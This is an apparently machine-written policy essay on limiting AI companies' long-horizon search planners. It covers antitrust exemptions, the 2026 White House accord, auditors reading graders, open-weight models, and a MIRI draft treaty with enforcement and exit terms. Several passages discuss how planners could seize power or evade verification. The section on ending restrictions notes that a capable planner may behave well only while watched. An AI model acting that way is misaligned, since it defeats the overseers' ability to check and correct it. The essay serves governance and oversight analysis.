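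Outsiders must also be able to tell when a pledge's condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but left the details to later agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but only Anthropic would know when it had reached that conclusion.

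### Rivals who agree not to compete

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. A promise by the leading AI companies not to sell long-horizon planners could well count as limiting output. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

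Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument, that competition pushes them into building unsafe planners.

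Two cases against carmakers involved conduct even closer to an agreement on technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Unlike those agreements, which made products dirtier, a limit on search is meant to make products safer. European law sometimes allows agreements that improve products. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales to stop making and importing their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and the makers would still compete on price and quality. Buyers could still get a more efficient washing machine. A ban on planners is harder to defend on these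 grounds, because a customer who wanted software to run a supply chain for a year might find nothing similar on sale.

The legal risk depends on the form of the commitment. A company may decide on its own not to build a planner. A public offer to stop if rivals stop is riskier because the FTC has acted against invitations to collude even when nobody accepted them. Companies may jointly ask Congress for a law, since American courts protect petitions to the government.

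An exemption from antitrust law has to come from Congress, so a president's approval does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

Congress has already created one possible model. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored. The Attorney General must first find that no less restrictive agreement would do the job. Officials used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the Act is mainly about increasing supply, so a new law would be safer for an agreement to withhold a product. It would need to:

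- permit companies to refrain from building or running the planners that the clause defines, and to share the information needed to check compliance;
- exclude any discussion of prices, customers, wages or the release dates of permitted products;
- protect the companies from private lawsuits and state competition law as well as federal prosecution;
- let any developer join on the same terms, so that the founders cannot use the agreement against newcomers;
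- put a public official in charge of the meetings;
- expire after perhaps two years unless the government finds that the danger remains.

The European Commission would have to give separate approval, because an American exemption does not bind it.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about testing and admitting outside evaluators, since neither limits what rivals sell. But it would be bad advice for an agreement not to build systems that plan by search, because that would limit what they sell.

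### From a petition to auditors

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

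By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow. As a first step, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access to each company, with offices, badges and laptops like those of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This was the closest that companies came in 2026 to a successful chain of pledges, though it concerned access and not a product.

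David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, thought the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline them. He also called the alarm "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

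On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the terms. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team checks these controls, and then an outside auditor does. An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

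The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced any way to enforce it.

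The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadlines are voluntary too, and there is none for finishing an audit.

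### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could increase over time.

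Critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for advocating regulation, as Amodei acknowledged in September. Capture means that companies shape, for their own benefit, the rules meant to restrain them. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

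The objection has some force. If auditors and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but half of sales for one that sells $40 million. Exempting small developers would remove much of the problem. The objection doesn't justify having companies slow down alone, as Sacks advised in September, because that would leave each of them exposed to its rivals. The product liability he prefers would not solve this either. It can deter harms that a company could pay for, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that ended human control, and there might be no court left to order payment.

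The proposal's prospects are uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the plan outside Anthropic.

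### None of the documents restricts search

No provision in these documents forbids a company from generating plans, scoring them and acting on the best, or limits how far ahead a system plans.

| Document | What it concerns | Provision closest to a limit on search |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Tools for controlling the pace of development | None |
| White House accord, September | Monitoring, audits and board oversight | Controls to stop models from hacking other systems |
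| Amodei's proposed law, November | Risk assessment, testing, evaluators and pace | A wait before a new model helps to build the next |
| Altman and Brockman's post, November | How capable AI becomes compared with people | A limit on ability, which would rise over time |

The last row refers to a short post that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes their proposal for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit might rule out the planners that worry Cohen and colleagues, but testing for compliance would be as hard as with any other capability rule.

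Anthropic's 14-day wait is the most useful precedent because, like the draft clause, it forbids one use of a model while allowing others. To check compliance, an evaluator would need records showing which jobs the new model ran and whether any were AI research. To check for long-horizon planning, the evaluator would need the same records and the graders.

### How much the companies gave up

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems started to improve themselves rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect much harm to the business.

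Other steps look like bigger sacrifices. A six-week delay in training gives competitors time to catch up, if the company would otherwise have started on schedule. Reece notes that OpenAI also paused training for a time in 2026, and ABC News reports that it put off its stock market listing while it worked on safety. Each company acted alone, so these steps show some willingness to make sacrifices without an agreement, but not that a company would give up a product for years.

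The joint commitment burdened the companies least. In the payoff model, deterring a breach requires both detection and a penalty. The accord provides for auditors, who raise the chance of detection, but it imposes no penalty. Even if auditors caught every breach, only the threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law would deter a company.

On balance, the events of 2026 support the view that companies agree jointly only to what demands little of them. But a stronger agreement would need some of the same commitments. A search restriction depends on outsiders who can read code and question staff, and companies that refused such access in 2024 might have made any restriction impossible to check. If the auditors start work and publish unwelcome findings, the accord could become the basis for enforceable rules.

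### Adding a restriction on search

The six companies could add the draft clause to the accord as a fifth commitment, once they had an exemption from competition law. It might read:

> Each company will obey the planning clause, keep a register of every program or model that scores plans for a covered system, and stop serving customers who use a covered system to break the clause.

The second sentence is needed because a customer can request 1,000 plans from a permitted chatbot and grade them on its own computers. The company would see 1,000 requests for the same thing, which would suggest a search but not prove it. A customer could hide the repetition by rewording the requests or using several accounts.

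**Access.** The accord's auditors check whether a company's own controls work as intended, so they could approve a company that ran a long-horizon planner under excellent supervision. The new commitment would have to give auditors access to the graders, the code around each model, the reward code, the training logs and a sample of actual jobs. Suppose a company registers 10,000 graders and ten of them break the clause. An auditor who read 300 at random would have a 26% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and would need to read about 2,600 for a 95% chance. Auditors could work faster by sorting the graders by purpose and reading those concerned with business strategy, finance or AI research. They would use the sample of jobs to look for graders the company never registered.

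Under the December terms, the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. A common fund could pay the auditors instead, with an independent body assigning them to companies. To protect trade secrets, the auditors would tell the other signatories only whether a company was complying.

No company will want to start alone, so the commitment should take effect only when enough of them have signed. If each of the six independently has a 90% chance of signing, the commitment has a 53% chance of taking effect if all six must sign and an 89% chance if at least five must. But the company that doesn't sign might be the one with the best model. A sensible compromise would require the signature of every developer whose training runs exceed a high threshold, and let smaller ones join later. The signatories could suspend the commitment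 if an auditor confirmed a serious breach or an outsider began selling a comparable planner.

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example would lose $200 million a year by not selling software that runs supply chains. If auditors had a 50% chance of catching a breach each year, the fine would have to be at least $400 million to deter one. If the chance were 10%, the fine would have to be at least $2 billion, twice the company's annual sales. It would have to be higher still if the software also took customers from rivals.

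Companies could not easily set fines like these by contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the loss a breach is likely to cause, so a private agreement cannot make up for poor detection with a very large fine. A law can impose such a fine, and it could also take away what the cheater gained. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had built with customers' pictures, and a similar order could cover a planner and any model trained on its choices. Companies could write the rule and start the audits themselves, but they would need Congress for the exemption and the penalty.

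### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can run the model and put a search program around it. At the speeds assumed earlier, eight chips running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could search among 1,000 answers about 350 times a day. The developer has no record of these searches, no customer account to close and no way to recall the weights.

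A licence could forbid long-horizon planning. A large business would probably obey for fear of a lawsuit, but an anonymous user would not. A law could make companies that rent out chips enforce the same terms, though this would mostly affect users who need thousands of chips.

Deciding before publication is more effective. Signatories could promise to release a model only if they would be content for anyone to add search to it. Testing the model with a strong search program would help, although later graders may be better than any the developer tried. A limit on the training computation of released models would be cruder but easier to check. Agreement might be hard to reach, because two of the accord's signatories, Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, have disagreed all year about open models and China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

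A promise by the six companies would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have released their own reasoning models. R1 was about four months behind o1-preview. If released models stay that far behind, a ban on building planners with the signatories' best models would delay outsiders' planners of similar ability by only a few months. The ban would still keep the signatories, which have far more chips and probably better graders, from building the strongest planners.

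The draft clause's threshold of 10^24 operations is also a problem because R1, which anyone can download for free, is already above it. Signatories would have to give up planners that their competitors could build from R1. A company agreement would work better with a threshold set just above the best model that anyone can download, and raised as released models improve. This would permit some planners that the original clause forbids, which would be reckless if planners built on released models were already dangerous. But in that case the companies' restraint would not be enough, and the rule would have to bind everyone who runs such a model.

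## An agreement among states: terms, penalties and exit

Only governments can bind everyone who runs a model, and each can do so only within its own territory. A ban that covers several countries therefore needs a treaty. The treaty must name its members, define the forbidden activity and provide for inspection. It must also specify what happens after a breach, how members treat countries that stay outside, and when the restrictions end.

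*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft agreement of fifteen articles that covers terms, penalties and exit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft limits how developers train models but does not limit search.

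### Members and votes

The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Almost every country would therefore have to join, and the main reward would be access to AI chips. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island, so Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

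An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each of these surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about biological weapons. The draft partly compensates by protecting each side's intelligence gathering and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

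### What the draft forbids

The limits depend on how many operations a developer uses in training.

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

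The upper limit is the same as the threshold in the draft clause on planning, and about a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Any larger group would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. An appendix allows two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives only 120 days. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

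Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and faster AI chips. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but propose it because better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

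### Why search threatens the draft

Scher and colleagues warn that innovations making "much better use of inference" would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification. If running an existing model differently could make it dangerous, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which they expect would require more invasive inspection. In 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this risk to matter much, though they saw OpenAI's o-series as an early sign of change. Models are now much more capable, so that judgement is harder to rely on.

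Search is this kind of innovation. The draft lets people keep using models trained before the treaty and own up to sixteen unmonitored H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, sixteen chips could run about 700 searches a day, each choosing among 1,000 answers. By Forethought's rule of thumb, such a search might make a model trained with the permitted 10^24 operations perform like one trained with more than 10^26, provided the search method kept improving results.

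The training limits would not stop distillation either. If each of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 had 10,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. This is less than a sixth of the amount that requires approval, so a developer could train an old model on a planner's choices in the same way.

The draft does not make clear whether it restricts research on search. The commentary says that the ban should cover better algorithms for inference, but the article lists only training methods and chips. The draft's definition of frontier methods also excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, and search does not change them. Negotiators could close this gap with a sentence, but published search methods would remain available.

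### A narrow ban or a broad one

States could ban only search-based planning over long horizons, or they could limit frontier development as a whole, as the MIRI draft does.

Developers would give up much less under the narrow ban than under the broad one. They could still train larger chatbots, systems that imitate human work and systems that answer scientific questions, and would lose only the products that need long-horizon planning. For the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, most of the loss came from one product, software that runs supply chains. Under the broad ban, it could keep selling its existing models but would lose the improvements that come from larger training runs. Developers that give up less are also less tempted to cheat. If Cohen and colleagues are right that long-term planners are the main danger, the broad ban forbids much useful work for little extra safety.

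The broad ban is far easier to check. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors can measure it without deciding what a grader is for. The ban also covers networks that learn to plan without anyone intending it. Scher and colleagues add that it would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI to make weapons, so a government might support it without accepting any theory about planners. But it leaves existing models in use, and someone can add search to them.

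The narrow ban may be workable for companies in one country, because an independent auditor can read their graders. But the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read the graders in their military systems. Without that access, a treaty that bans only planning would rest largely on trust, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

As a compromise, a treaty could extend the draft's rules for medium-sized training runs to larger ones. Under those rules, developers must show inspectors all the training code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list. The treaty could keep reinforcement learning on rewards more than 30 days away off that list. Developers could then train large models for most purposes, and inspectors would check the reward code when the project was hardest to hide. But each side would have to let its rival's inspectors see its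 most valuable training methods. The compromise also would not catch a network that learned long-horizon planning from short tasks, or a customer who added a grader later. It therefore makes more sense as a way to loosen a broad limit than as a substitute for one.

### Punishing a state

Under the MIRI draft, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. The Executive Council can then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or attack its data centres, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. The council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's own vote, and in practice each would have to act on its own to punish the other.

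| Response | Why a cheater might doubt the threat | How it could escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The accuser may not want to reveal its intelligence sources | The accused may leave the treaty |
| Cutting off chips | The cheater may make its own chips or already have enough | It may withhold minerals or other supplies in return |
| Sanctions | They also hurt the countries that impose them | A trade war may spread to other disputes |
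| Sabotage | The cheater may have copies of the model elsewhere | It may mistake the sabotage for the start of a wider attack |
| Force | Attacking a nuclear power could be worse than the breach | War |

Cutting off chips is a weak threat against China because the United States already withholds the best ones. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own. The United States could instead offer better chips in return for compliance and stop supplying them after a breach. This would give China something to lose, but it would also reduce the American lead.

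Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also cite stronger actions, including the 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges (revealed in 2010), and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had.

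The payoff model gives a rough idea of when force would make sense. Suppose a breach creates a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses 20 points, and an air strike would halve that chance. The strike would reduce each country's expected loss by 1.5 points. If it might also start a nuclear war in which each would lose 20 points, it is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 7.5%. A cheater that expects its rival to reason this way has little reason to fear a strike.

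Mistaken accusations make it more dangerous to use force against a suspected violator. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real project 90% of the time but report one 5% of the time when none exists. If they report a project, the chance that it exists is only 27%. A search program on a few chips would leave weaker evidence than a large training run, so force is especially ill-suited to enforcing a ban on search. Smaller penalties that a government can reverse, such as suspending chip deliveries, are more credible because a mistake would do less harm.

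### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They expected that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they suggested that states agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

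Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project must act before the project succeeds, based on a guess about how close it is. There is also no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. The threat may encourage developers to hide their work or spread it over many sites, and a state that expects sabotage may hurry.

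Sabotage might help to enforce a limit on training, but it could not replace a treaty that covers search. A defender could argue that sabotage might be worthwhile even if it only delays a project. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months, so delaying American developers by that long would erase it. This argument is partly convincing for large training runs, which rivals can see and disrupt. It is much less convincing for search, because a developer can add a planner to a finished model in days and keep copies of both in several places.

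### Ending the restrictions

A treaty needs a way to end because safe planners would be very useful, and because governments may refuse to sign something they can never leave. Finke looked at agreements including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None has a test for whether its purpose has been achieved and it can end. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early.

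Finke distinguishes relaxing a limit from ending an agreement, and expects governments to relax limits in steps. A good condition for relaxing a limit would reflect the real level of risk, even when companies tried hard to meet it on paper. The parties should also be able to agree on whether it had been met, keep control of their own policies, and point to earlier treaties where something similar had worked. If governments feared AI as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke would put accuracy about the risk first and control over policy second.

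It is hard to find a condition for ending the agreement that is both clear and a good test of safety. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has expired, but its expiry doesn't show that AI is safe, and companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could assess safety directly, but governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept. A list of research problems to solve, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, would be clearer, though the solutions might not be enough to make AI safe. Finke recommends a fixed period followed by conditions for safe development, written by a new organisation founded at the start of the period.

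The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have solved alignment problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a single internationally monitored project to continue development. Because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. If the limits instead had a fixed term that both countries had to renew, either could end them by refusing. Keeping the limits by default is safer if releasing a dangerous planner could be irreversible, but a government that expects to change its mind may refuse to join on those terms.

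The proposals also differ on leaving early. Finke suggests four months' notice, which is how long the fastest data centre construction so far has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Few powerful states would accept those terms. But a country that left with its chips and models intact could start running planners the same day, so four months may be too short unless the others can prepare in that time.

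Good behaviour is not enough evidence to relax a ban on planners, because a capable planner may behave well only while people are watching. A better test would not depend on the planner's cooperation. Suppose one team secretly trains 59 models to plan months ahead and mixes them with ordinary models, and a second team has to find them. If the second team finds all 59 without flagging any ordinary ones, the parties can be 95% confident that its method detects at least 95% of planners of that kind. A more capable planner, or one that arose by accident, might be harder to find.

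The parties would therefore also need a planner designed, like Cohen's agent in the sealed room, to have no incentive to seize power, and evidence that the real system met the design's assumptions. They could then raise the permitted horizon from 30 days to perhaps 60, and repeat the tests before raising it again. This work would require training some long-horizon planners, so the treaty would have to license small experiments at monitored sites. The MIRI draft already allows exceptions for safety evaluations.

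### Government positions in late 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready for their treaty, and describe six stages:

1. The United States and China make joint declarations and start sharing information about AI.
2. They set up secure channels and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
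5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Countries use the solutions to develop it safely.

The US and Chinese governments have taken a few early steps. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

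In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement would not restrict search in any case, because a system could compare 10,000 plans of attack and give the best one to a general, whose approval would satisfy the rule.

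The United States is still trying to stay ahead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

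Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't limit training computation or planning horizon, and it excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. Europe would still matter to any treaty that limited chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips.
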